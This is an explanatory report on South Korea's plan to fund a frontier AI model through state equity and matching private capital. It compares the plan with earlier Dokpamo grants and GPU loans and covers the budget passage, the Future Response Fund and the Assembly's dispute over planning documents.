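# State equity and private capital as the funding model for South Korea's frontier AI model project

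## What the ministry announced and what remains undecided

South Korea's frontier AI project is a government programme, due to start in 2027, to build a Korean model close to the world's most capable general-purpose AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models. The Ministry of Science and ICT plans to invest about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion) of public money in the venture that builds the model, and the state would own part of that venture. The ministry has previously supported AI developers with grants and computing time. Its main scheme so far, the national foundation model project (nicknamed "Dokpamo" in Korean), is a competition that began in 2025 and eliminates teams in stages.

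Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung presented the plan to reporters in Seoul on 2 October 2026, and the press published it on 5 October. The state would buy shares, and private investors would have to commit a corresponding sum. The ministry would pick the developer in a competition open to startups and to companies that had never taken part in Dokpamo. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, wrote that Ryu had named a special purpose company, created for this one project, as one option for receiving the money. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*, transcribed a more guarded answer, in which Ryu said that people had naturally read a special purpose company into the word "equity" and that the ministry had not yet decided which firm would lead or how others would join it.

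The briefing left some confusion behind. Reporters kept asking whether the new project would replace Dokpamo, and that night the ministry sent out a clarification, which 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, summarised. The frontier AI project is separate and new; Dokpamo continues, and the ministry will choose its last two teams in February 2027. (Nam's article has them chosen by the end of 2026, which the clarification contradicts.)

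### Grants, shares and matching money

A developer that receives a state grant (*chulyeon*, 출연) must spend the money on a specified purpose, such as renting processors to train a model, and account for it. The state gets no stake in the company. If the model later becomes very profitable, the gain goes to the developer's existing owners, and the state benefits only indirectly, through taxes and a stronger industry.

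Now suppose the state pays the same 100 won for newly issued shares, which makes it an equity investment (*chulja*, 출자). The developer can rent the same processors, but the state now owns part of the company. The size of its stake depends on the share price. A company worth 300 won before the deal is worth 400 won with the new cash, so 100 won buys a quarter. If the company grows to 1,000 won, the state's quarter is worth 250 won. The state can sell it, or keep it and collect a quarter of any profits the company pays out. If the company fails, the shares are worth nothing and the 100 won is gone, as it would have been under a grant. Unlike a borrower, the company pays no interest and never has to return the 100 won. The shares usually carry votes, whereas a grant-giver can influence a company only through the conditions of the grant.

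Under the matching condition, the state invests only if private investors do too. If the state and private investors each put 100 won into a new company with no assets, at the same price per share, each side owns half. If private investors put in 200 won instead, the state's share falls to a third, even though it still invests 100 won.

The plan's commentators use "special purpose company" (SPC) to mean a new company with only one project. It would hold the money, equipment and contracts for the model. Investors' returns would depend on the model alone, and they could normally lose no more than they had paid in. If the state instead bought shares in an existing firm, someone would first have to value the rest of the firm's business.

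According to Nam, the ministry chose equity so that the returns could ultimately reach the public. Unlike a grant, equity can bring the state a return, but how much depends on the terms. In the example, the same 100 won can buy a half, a third or a quarter of the company. That stake brings a return only if the company becomes worth something and the state can sell its shares or draw profits from them.

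### What the money would buy

The cabinet approved the ministry's 2027 budget proposal on 1 September, before the briefing. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry requested 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, chips for training AI models) of the class of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, and another 0.8 trillion won for about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality training data. A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit.

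The two budget items add up to 4.65 trillion won. The ministry has not given this total itself, but it probably explains why press reports differ on the size of the project. Most reports round it up to 4.7 trillion. An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, dropped the second decimal and used 4.6 trillion at a parliamentary audit on 6 October, which 서 (2026) covered in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*. Ryu's "about 5 trillion won" looks like a looser rounding of the same money. It is 350 billion won above the calculated total, about three times the 120 billion won or so at which the ministry valued six months of computing time for all three remaining Dokpamo teams, as 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

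Two larger figures also circulate: 5.59 trillion won, the budget heading for top-level AI models and technology, which covers this programme and others, and 9.42 trillion won, the ministry's entire AI budget.

The percentage and unit prices here are again this report's calculations, not the ministry's. Chips account for 83% of the 4.65 trillion won, at 385 million won (about $285,000) per GPU. That price makes more sense if it covers servers, networking and perhaps the space to house them as well as the processors, but Seo gives one sum for "securing" the chips and does not break it down. The data would cost 0.8 won per token, or 800,000 won per million. That is expensive for the kind of text developers collect from the web, which suggests that the ministry has licensed or specially made material in mind.

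If the chips and data use up the state's contribution, private investors would largely have to cover salaries, electricity and the laboratory's other costs. Specifying the purchases in advance is also somewhat at odds with buying shares, because a shareholder ordinarily pays cash and lets the company's managers decide how to spend it. The ministry has already decided what most of the money is for, before there is a company or a manager. It could pay cash on condition that the company buys GPUs, or it could buy the GPUs itself and exchange them for shares. Ryu does not say which in the published answers, and the second option would require agreeing on a valuation for hardware that loses value quickly.

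### How good the model should be

Ryu told reporters that matching American companies, with their enormous capital, was not a realistic goal. He thought that with about 5 trillion won from the state and a corresponding amount from private investors, Korea could aim for a model that comes close to China's best open models. The developer of an open model publishes its trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. Ryu argued that giving each Dokpamo team 1,000 GPUs could not keep up with the frontier, and that the companies and experts the ministry consulted had agreed that resources needed to be concentrated.

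Other accounts describe a more ambitious goal. On 8 September The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) described a model on a par with global frontier models. 박 (2026), in *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, wrote that the aim was to surpass the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Ryu's own wording is the most modest of the three, and it is the safest guide to the ministry's aim because two transcripts of the briefing record it in nearly the same form.

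The goal of coming "close to China's best" is not yet specific enough to test. Dokpamo's teams are to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models of the preceding six months. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), Ryu called such a percentage too vague for the new project and said that the ministry was working with experts on something more concrete. He wanted a level at which the public would agree that the money had been worth spending. The new goal is also too vague without a fixed date and set of tests, because China's best models will have improved by the time a Korean model is ready.

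The choice of rival also matters to investors because customers can download an open Chinese model and run it on their own machines without paying its developer. People would need another reason to pay for a Korean model of about the same quality, such as security, better Korean-language ability or a guaranteed buyer. Ryu described the model as a national security asset, which may justify the expense whether or not it earns money. 김 (2026) reported in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that companies and academics were asking in early December for the government itself to create the first demand for Korean AI.

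### The timetable

After the September proposal and the October briefing, the ministry needed the National Assembly to approve the budget. Ryu had said that the ministry could hardly invite applications before then, and that it would do so as soon as the vote was over. The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The parties also agreed to create the Future Response Fund, the planned source of the state's equity, but cut its spending programmes from 45.4 to 39 trillion won. *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) does not specify which programmes the cut affected.

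Funding for the frontier project was probably not cut much. 김's headline on 3 December still put the AI budget at 9.4 trillion won, which matches the September figure to one decimal place. The frontier project accounts for half of that, so a deep cut to it would show in the total unless increases elsewhere offset it. This evidence is indirect, and the final amount needs to be confirmed from the budget itself.

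As of 5 December 2026, the ministry does not appear to have published the call for applications, whose contents companies have been waiting for since the autumn. Nam reported that the ministry would outline the criteria before the end of October, but Choi Dong-won, the official in charge of AI infrastructure policy, said at the same briefing that budget procedure prevented the ministry from announcing details before the vote. In mid-October, 유 (2026) complained in the opinion column *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that firms still could not tell how the ministry would select them or what form its support would take.

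Ryu hopes to choose the recipient in February 2027 at the earliest and to begin development soon afterwards. He named no month for the start, but a choice in late February would make it March at the earliest. The schedule is tight. A call in mid-December would leave about eleven weeks until the end of February for companies to form consortia and find private money. The Korea Development Bank (KDB), a state-owned policy bank, also has to review the investment, which Ryu himself warned takes a long time. The ministry also wants to take the final Dokpamo results into account, and it does not expect those until the middle of February. One of Dokpamo's expert judges objected that the new competition opens before the old one has finished, so the remaining teams must decide whether to apply without knowing if they have won.

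### Terms still to be settled

On 23 October the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the Assembly's science committee that the ministry was still discussing whether to invest through an SPC or in some other way, according to 서's *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (2026). The plans for "an independent fund" mentioned in The Korea Herald's September article may have referred only to the Future Response Fund, which Financial News' *Government to Invest KRW 4.7 Trillion in Developing 'Global Frontier AI'* (2026) named the same evening as the channel for the money.

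The matching ratio is almost as unclear. Ryu asked for private investment that "corresponds" to the state's, which could mean an equal amount or only a substantial one. At the October audit, Park spoke of 11 trillion won from private investors, more than twice the public sum. Ryu said the ministry had not begun to examine the question of foreign investors in earnest. He gave no percentage for the state's share in his published answers.

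The table gives the position on 5 December 2026, with the proposals that officials had made by the end of October.

| Term | Decided | Proposed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | The 2027 budget and the Future Response Fund | About 4.7 trillion won, paid for shares | The exact amount after the Assembly's cut to the fund |
| Vehicle | Nothing | An SPC, as one option | Whether to create a new company, buy into an existing one or use a fund |
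| State share | Nothing | No figure | The percentage, and the price per share that determines it |
| Matching ratio | Nothing | A private sum "corresponding" to the state's | The ratio, the deadline, and whether computing time or other contributions count |
| Voting rights | Nothing | No published terms | Votes, board seats and any power to block decisions |
| Foreign investors | Nothing | No position | Whether to admit them, and up to what share |
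| Exit | Nothing | Returns that reach the public | When and to whom the state could sell, and what happens if no buyer appears |

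## How Korea supported AI developers before: grants, computing time and data

Dokpamo, the national foundation model project, gives AI developers most of its support in kind. The ministry lends the competing teams GPUs, buys training data for them and helps to pay researchers they recruit abroad, but takes no shares in the teams. Three public agencies run the project with the ministry. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) supplies the GPUs and the National Information Society Agency (NIA) supplies the data, according to ETRI, a state research institute that took part.

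The ministry opened the competition on 20 June 2025, and Asia Business Daily's *Korean-Style ChatGPT in the Works* reported the terms. The ministry would choose up to five teams, evaluate them every six months and reduce the number of teams as it went. Teams could be consortia but had to include university students. Each team's model had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of recent global models, so the target rises whenever a foreign laboratory releases a better one. In the interview that 이 transcribed, Ryu said that the project was aimed at a moving target from the start.

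In August 2025 the ministry picked teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Kakao and KT also applied but lost, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025).

### Processors, data and staff

The call promised each team 500 GPUs at first and more than 1,000 later. The ministry had 157.6 billion won to lease GPUs from private owners until mid-2026, and would then lend from the 10,000 that the state was buying. For the first stage it offered 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100, according to Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Two of the five contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, got none because they had won a separate tender under which the state paid them to supply the leased chips that their three rivals used.

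Digital Today gave the amounts for the second stage, by which time a startup, Motif Technologies, had joined the competition.

| Stage | GPUs lent |
|---|---|
| First, from August 2025 | LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI: 512 B200 or 1,024 H100 each. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud: none |
| Second, until August 2026 | LG AI Research: 512 B200. Upstage: 512 H100. Motif: 768 B200. SK Telecom: none |
| Third, September 2026 to January 2027 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage: about 1,000 B200 each |

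The second-stage GPU loans were uneven. If one B200 counts for two H100s, as the first-stage offer implies, Upstage had only a third of Motif's computing power (a calculation, not an official figure). But Motif joined late and had less time to use it.

안 reported that Choi Dong-won, the ministry's AI infrastructure official, valued the third-stage loan at about 40 billion won per team, assuming a six-month lease. That is roughly 6.7 million won (about $5,000) per GPU per month.

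The call also offered each team up to 10 billion won a year for jointly purchased data, 3 to 5 billion for building and processing its own data, and up to 2 billion towards the pay and research costs of recruits from abroad. These add up to at most 17 billion won a year, compared with 80 billion for a year's computing at the third-stage rate. By this calculation, computing makes up about four-fifths of the support, nearly the same proportion as in the frontier AI project.

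Spending on data seems to have stayed below the ceiling. The Korea Times reported that the project would jointly buy datasets worth about 10 billion won, including material from the National Archives and Statistics Korea, and provide broadcast video worth another 20 billion. The total for all five teams was therefore about 30 billion won, while the call allowed 50 billion for joint purchases alone. Only Upstage asked for help with staff, and the ministry agreed to cover salaries and research expenses for the overseas team the company recruited. Under the call, this support would last through 2027 even if a team dropped out of the competition.

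### What the teams gave in return

In exchange, the ministry asked for openness and public benefit. The call favoured models that others could download and build on, and it listed the number of derivative models as a factor in the evaluation. Applicants also had to explain how they would contribute to the country, for example by widening public access to AI. Motif promised to release the weights, code and optimisation libraries of its planned models on terms that allow commercial use, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI" (Comprehensive)*.

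The teams also had to contribute their own resources. The government's matching ratio depended on the firm's size and how much of its model it opened up, which presumably favored smaller firms and more open models. Private matching therefore predates the frontier AI project. But a Dokpamo firm contributes to its own model, whereas an investor in the frontier project may be buying into a venture that another company leads.

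Openness also benefited the public without a financial return, because any Korean company could use a released model for free. Shareholders who expect a profit have less reason to give the weights away. The ministry may therefore have to choose between the free access it sought from Dokpamo and the financial return it now seeks from equity, or divide the model into open and paid versions.

### How five teams became three

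The first evaluation eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry judged that Naver Cloud's model, which reused a component of Alibaba's Qwen, was not independent enough. It then held an extra selection, in which Motif won a place in February 2026. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) also counts Kakao as eliminated, but Kakao was never one of the five developers.

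On 18 August the ministry dropped Motif after the second evaluation, despite the startup's strong results on global benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). The scoring explains why (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, with 25 from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a foreign company's combined measure of model ability, and 15 from NIA's own tests of mathematics, Korean, safety and other skills. Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 points for each team's technology, results and expected benefits. Users awarded the last 25, with up to 15 from 49 heads of AI startups and up to 10 from 185 members of the public.

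The full scores appeared nine days later, in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif scored 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, the best result of any Korean model, as 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* pointed out. Ryu said Motif had lost ground on usability, which carried considerable weight, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. At the same briefing, Ryu said it was hard to call any one category decisive.

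The scores fit the first of those statements better. Without the 25 user points, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG AI Research 50.1, so LG would have been eliminated instead (again a calculation). But Ryu said that the general public's 10 points did not change who was eliminated, and the published figures support this.

Experts disagreed more about how to measure usability than about whether it should count. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), the data-company executive Park Seung-hee warned that users judge the interface and the attached tools along with the model. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University wanted reproducible figures, such as response time and the cost of running the model, instead of impressions. Lee would also use the foreign index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30% of the score, to keep the national budget from serving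 a foreign leaderboard. The index's 25% weight in August was already within that range.

A second dispute was over an allegation of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to published tests. The ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the allegation did not affect the scores.

The ministry released the results in stages. It first named only the teams that had advanced, added the top score in each category two days later, and published the full results on 27 August after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. The ministry maintained that it had worked out the criteria with the teams and that none had objected to the final version. In September it rejected Motif's formal objection and said it would explain its specific reasons later. For the third evaluation, Ryu wants each firm to confirm in writing that it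 has understood the criteria.

The published scores do not show how close any team came to the 95% target. The evaluation ranked the four teams against one another, so a team could stay in by beating the weakest. A buyer of shares in the frontier project would instead need a test that compares the model with its foreign competitors.

### When the ministry will choose the last two

The ministry will choose the two winners in February 2027. It had planned to choose them by the end of 2026, according to Nam's September article, but the third stage now runs until the end of January. On the day Motif was eliminated, 박 (2026), in *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*, already reported that the choice would come in early 2027. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported in October that the ministry had confirmed February.

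It is less clear what the winners will receive. Ryu told reporters on 2 October that he was still considering whether to support them as before. In a clarification that night, the ministry promised a fourth round of support as originally planned. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, questioned whether that would be worthwhile, since companies and public institutions would probably prefer the frontier model once it existed. Bae, the minister, disagreed in a Facebook post that Nam quoted, arguing that industry also needs models suited to each field, with cost, speed and security in mind.

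### Who owns what under a grant

The National R&D Innovation Act, in force since 2021, sets the general rules for state-funded research. The institution that carries out the research ordinarily owns the results, so a company that develops a model with a grant owns the model. The Act counts equipment among the results, so the company normally also owns any GPUs it buys with grant money.

A profit-making owner pays the state a technology fee when it earns money from the results, either by licensing them to others or by using them in its own business. The Act's enforcement decree sets higher rates for larger companies and caps the total at a fraction of the grant, so the fee is more like a partial refund than a share in the profits. In the earlier example, the shares that the state bought for 100 won rose in value to 250 won, whereas the fees on a 100 won grant would have totalled less than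 100 won.

If the research fails and earns nothing, the company owes no fee and ordinarily does not have to return money it spent properly on honest work. The Act reserves its heaviest penalties, including exclusion from state research and a levy of several times the grant, for misconduct such as misusing funds.

These rules fit Dokpamo only loosely, because a team that borrows GPUs or uses jointly bought data does not receive money to spend. Asia Business Daily's account of the call mentions neither ownership of the models nor a technology fee. Suppliers own the leased chips that the teams use, and the state owns the purchased ones.

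A lender can also restrict what borrowers do. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* describes a separate scheme that the ministry runs for other users of state-owned GPUs. Universities and research institutes pay nothing, and companies pay 5 to 10% of the market price. Under the scheme's April 2026 call from NIPA, *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」 사용자 수시모집* (정보통신산업진흥원, 2026), users may not run commercial services on the GPUs or sublet them without approval. A frontier venture could hardly work under these rules, since selling access to its model is the most obvious way to earn a return for shareholders.

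The table sets out the grant baseline against which to judge the equity plan.

| Head | Research grant under the Act | Dokpamo |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of results | The institution that does the research | The call favours open release; the account of its terms is silent on ownership |
| Ownership of hardware | The institution, if it buys equipment with the grant | Private suppliers or the state |
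| Repayment | A capped technology fee, if a profit-making owner earns money from the results | No shares for the state; the public can use the open models |
| Control | Conditions on spending and reporting, but no votes | Six-monthly evaluations and the threat of elimination, but no votes |
| Selection | A call for proposals and a review | An open call for up to five teams, then elimination by score |
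| Failure | The state bears the loss of money properly spent | The team loses further GPU support; the state has lost the computing time but keeps the chips it bought |

The ministry can cut teams every six months, a form of control it could lose as a shareholder. If a Dokpamo team does badly, the ministry can stop lending it computing time after the team has used about 40 billion won's worth. A company that has sold shares to the ministry keeps the cash however its model turns out. The ministry could keep some control by paying in instalments that depend on results, but it has published no such condition.

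### Why the ministry moved from grants to equity

The government wanted a larger project before it chose to fund one with equity. Ryu traced this to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and they agreed that competition in AI had moved to a different level. The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was unconvinced, writing that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the ministry designed Dokpamo and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

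Bae explained the change of method to the Assembly's science committee on 23 October. The ministry had first considered asking Dokpamo's two eventual winners to build the frontier model. But Dokpamo gave each firm about 1,000 GPUs, and the new project would give 10,000 or more. Bae expected the increase to draw accusations that the state was giving too much support to particular firms. The ministry therefore consulted the finance authorities, 이 reported, and made the plan a separate project with its own call for applications and equity instead of a grant.

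This account comes from the minister, Bae, who was answering questions from opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha. Park complained that the ministry had withheld planning documents. Bae replied that it had handed over all the official records, but that the finance authorities would only let lawmakers inspect the draft budget request. Earlier statements are consistent with Bae's account. On the day Motif was eliminated, the ministry said it was discussing a new support system with other departments (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). Two weeks later it was still studying how to link the new model to Dokpamo.

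Bae presented the new call and the switch to equity as a single answer to the charge of favouritism. Each measure needs its own assessment because the charge can mean several things.

One objection is that the wrong firms would get the money. Dokpamo's teams competed for about 1,000 GPUs each, and a firm that stayed out or lost might have bid differently for ten times as many. The competition can also be close. In August, LG AI Research and Motif were 3.2 points apart out of 100. Under the first plan, a similar margin in February could have decided who built the frontier model. An open call solves much of this problem, as long as its terms don't favour Dokpamo's winners. But the ministry could have held an open call and then given the winner a grant, so this objection is no reason to prefer equity.

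The charge can also mean that the state would be making a gift to private owners, and equity does help with that. Suppose a company worth 300 won receives 100 won from the state. If the money is a grant, the company is then worth 400 won and its existing owners are 100 won richer. If the state instead buys a quarter of the company, the owners' remaining three-quarters are worth 300 won, the same as before. But if the state accepts only a tenth for its 100 won, its shares are worth 40 won and the owners still gain 60. Equity therefore avoids a gift only if the state gets a fair price, and the ministry has not said how it will set one.

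Finally, too much support could go to too few firms. Neither change removes that worry, and the new plan may well make it worse, since a single venture could now receive what two winners would have shared. Ryu considers this concentration necessary to compete at all. Even at a fair share price, the chosen company would gain early access to scarce chips and the standing of a national champion. Park argued that a company with capital of 16 trillion won, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group. The lawmaker also feared that firms would feel pressed to invest, as 서 reported. A grant to the developer would not create that danger in the same way.

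Equity also creates a stronger conflict of interest than a grant does. As a shareholder, the state profits when its company beats other Korean developers, yet it also lends those developers GPUs and may buy their services. Ko Byung-chul, a professor at Keimyung University, told 김 that such purchases would let startups build a sales record. If public bodies chose the model that the state partly owns, those startups could make the complaint of favouritism that Bae had hoped to avoid.

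## Securing the public money: the Future Response Fund and the National Assembly

The ministry could not buy shares until the National Assembly approved the money. The Assembly did so on 2 December 2026 and cut little or nothing from the frontier AI project's funding. The ministry's final budget statement, summarised in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026), allots 4.6 trillion won to GPUs, data, talent and related needs so that work on a top-level Korean model can begin.

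It is unclear whether the drop from 4.7 to 4.6 trillion won is a small cut or rounding. Besides the chips and the data, the September request included 25 billion won to train generative AI specialists, as 서 reported, which brings the total to 4.675 trillion won (a calculation, like the others in this paragraph). Park Jeong-ha was already using 4.6 trillion at the audit on 6 October, eight weeks before the vote, so the figure may be the same request with the last digits dropped. But the ministry's statement rounds at least one other sum to the nearest 100 billion, giving 298.1 billion won as 300 billion. If it rounded the frontier money the same way, the final amount is between 4.55 and 4.65 trillion won, and the Assembly would have cut between 25 and 125 billion won, less than 3% of the request.

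The unchanged AI budget already suggested a small cut at most, and the ministry's total budget grew by 81.5 billion won during the Assembly's review (연, 2026, *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조원...AI･첨단과학기술 본격 투자*).

Neither account of the final statement mentions the planned purchase of shares or any condition on the money. But the Assembly can attach supplementary opinions to a budget, advising a ministry on how to use the money. These opinions do not have the force of the approved amounts, but a ministry that ignores them can expect questions the following year. Investors would need to read the opinions on the 2027 budget before treating the money as unconditional.

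### How the fund works

A boom in the chip industry has raised Korea's tax revenue far above normal, and the Future Response Fund was created to spread the spending of this windfall over several years. At an audit on 8 October, budget minister Park Hong-geun said the government did not want to use it up in a single year, according to 손 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 박홍근 “반도체 호황 재원, 청년·성장동력에 투자*.

Officials estimate how much the main national taxes would bring in if they followed their long-run trend. If the trend figure is 300 won and the treasury collects 340, the extra 40 won goes into the fund and the ordinary budget keeps the 300. For 2027, the government expected these taxes to exceed the trend by 158.5 trillion won. Together with deposits from other state accounts, this made up most of the 162.3 trillion won in the first draft, which 김 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은*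 described in September.

The final fund is larger, at 201.5 trillion won (about $150 billion), because the government is adding part of the 2026 tax windfall. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) reports that at most 40.4 trillion won of the windfall is available for the fund, before further deductions to cover shortfalls elsewhere. Tax revenue exceeded expectations by 56.2 trillion won, but the government will use 5 trillion of that to borrow less and 10.8 trillion for local governments.

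A master account collects and manages the money, and keeps 129.2 trillion won of it in reserve. Four other accounts pay for programmes:

| Account | Programme spending in 2027 (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| Growth | 13.71 |
| Regions | 9.85 |
| Education and talent | 9.03 |
| Youth | 6.38 |
| Total | 38.97 |

The frontier project almost certainly belongs to the growth account, which pays for new industries. At 4.7 trillion won it would take 34% of that account, and at 4.6 trillion it would still take a third. It also accounts for more than half of the 8.3 trillion won that the science ministry receives from the whole fund. (These shares are calculations.)

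The growth account is supposed to be able to lend money and buy shares as well as give grants, and the equity plan depends on its power to buy shares. News coverage of the final Act concentrates on the Assembly's control of the fund and on government debt, so the ministry's partners should check in the Act itself which forms of investment it allows. If it allows only some, there could be fewer investment vehicles to choose from.

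### What the parties agreed

Lawmakers fought over the fund for months, mostly over who would control it. On 24 August, members of both main parties asked for stronger Assembly oversight (박, 2026, *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요*). The opposition People Power Party feared that the government would treat the fund as pocket money or a permanent supplementary budget. Members of the governing Democratic Party supported its purpose but wanted to protect the Assembly's right to examine spending.

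The opposition also wanted to repay government debt first and objected that the fund would reduce the money going to local governments. The talks were still deadlocked on 1 December, the day before the legal deadline. *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나* (조, 2026) describes the compromise that followed, which kept the fund but gave the government less freedom to change the fund's spending and a legal basis for repaying bonds from the fund's spare money. The Assembly passed the fund's law the same day, according to *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련* (송, 2026).

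The fund's programme spending fell by 14%, from 45.4 to about 39 trillion won, because some programmes moved out of it. 임 reported that 11 programmes worth 6.9 trillion won went to the general budget and to other funds. They included a child allowance, payments for births and marriages, rental housing for young people and the relocation of public institutions. Without them, the September draft would have come to 38.5 trillion won, so the programmes that stayed in the fund grew by roughly half a trillion won in total (a calculation from rounded figures).

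The transfer helps explain how the frontier project could avoid a large cut. It also partly answers an earlier complaint about the fund's purpose. In September, 임 and 이 (2026) found in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* that the draft contained more than 7 trillion won of cash benefits and other direct support, 1.6 trillion won more than for AI. Removing the child allowance and similar payments made the fund look more like an investment fund, although the state still has to pay for them from elsewhere.

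The new limit on changes is more important for the frontier project. The draft law would have let the government change a major spending item by up to 30% without a vote, and the compromise lowered this to 20%. The National Finance Act sets the same 20% limit for most Korean public funds and reserves 30% for financial funds, such as credit guarantee funds. If the frontier project counts as its own major item, the government could add or remove up to 940 billion won without a vote, instead of 1.41 trillion won under the draft. At the unit price calculated earlier, 940 billion won would buy about 2,400 of the 10,000 GPUs.

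If the project is only one line within a larger item, the limit protects it less. Officials can generally move money between the lines of an item as long as the item's total stays the same, so they could in principle cut or increase the frontier project's funding by more than a fifth. The detailed fund plan should show which case applies. 임 noted that critics still consider the limit too loose, because 20% of an item worth trillions of won is a lot of money.

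The budget passed by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. The smaller Rebuilding Korea Party objected to how the two large parties had reached their agreement. Its floor leader, Kim Joon-hyung, said that committee review of the fund's law had effectively stopped and that undecided programmes had gone to a small group that kept no transcript, 조 reported. It is not known whether the frontier project was one of those programmes. If it was, the public may never learn what members said about it or why they cut it so little.

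### The dispute over the project's documents

The Assembly's science committee had tried to find out how the project began. On 6 October, Park Jeong-ha asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won, and where, and demanded the records of the meetings. Bae answered that the proposal was the minister's own and that the ministry had discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. Bae said some minutes were not ready because the project was still at the idea stage. Handing over records would require talks with the other offices involved, 서 reported.

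Bae's description seems inconsistent with the budget, which the cabinet had approved five weeks earlier with a specific number of chips and quantity of data. Bae may have meant that only the investment's structure was undecided, which was true. In that case, the ministry had asked for the money before it knew how to invest it.

The committee returned to the subject on 23 October, questioning Bae in both the morning and the afternoon, according to 이 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 종일 프런티어AI 공방…배경훈 "국가적인 전략자산 차원, 반드시 확보*. Bae denied that the president had ordered the project and said that the ministry had never heard the president's reaction directly. The minister also conceded that officials had taken minutes at only some meetings. Bae defended the project as a strategic asset that the country had to secure.

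Park's criticism was by then much sharper. According to 송 (2026), *박정하 "李정부 프론티어 AI 사업, 3쪽 자료로 예산 4조…AI 대장동 의문*, the lawmaker said that a budget of 4 trillion won rested on three pages of material and suggested that the project might become an "AI Daejang-dong". Daejang-dong is a district of Seongnam where a company owned jointly by the city and private investors developed land while President Lee Jae-myung was the city's mayor. The private investors made enormous profits, and the case became one of Korea's largest political scandals. Lee has denied wrongdoing. Park offered no evidence of corruption in the frontier project, and the ministry had not yet chosen a partner. But the comparison does point to a real danger in joint companies. If the contract is badly drafted, the public side can contribute a large part of the value and still receive a small part of the profit.

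The most useful document in the dispute is the draft budget request that, according to Park, the ministry sent to the finance authorities on 29 May. Bae said the finance authorities allowed only inspection because no ministry had given the Assembly such a draft before, 서 reported. Inspection is better than nothing, but without a copy, members will find it harder to have outside experts check the figures or to compare the draft line by line with the final budget.

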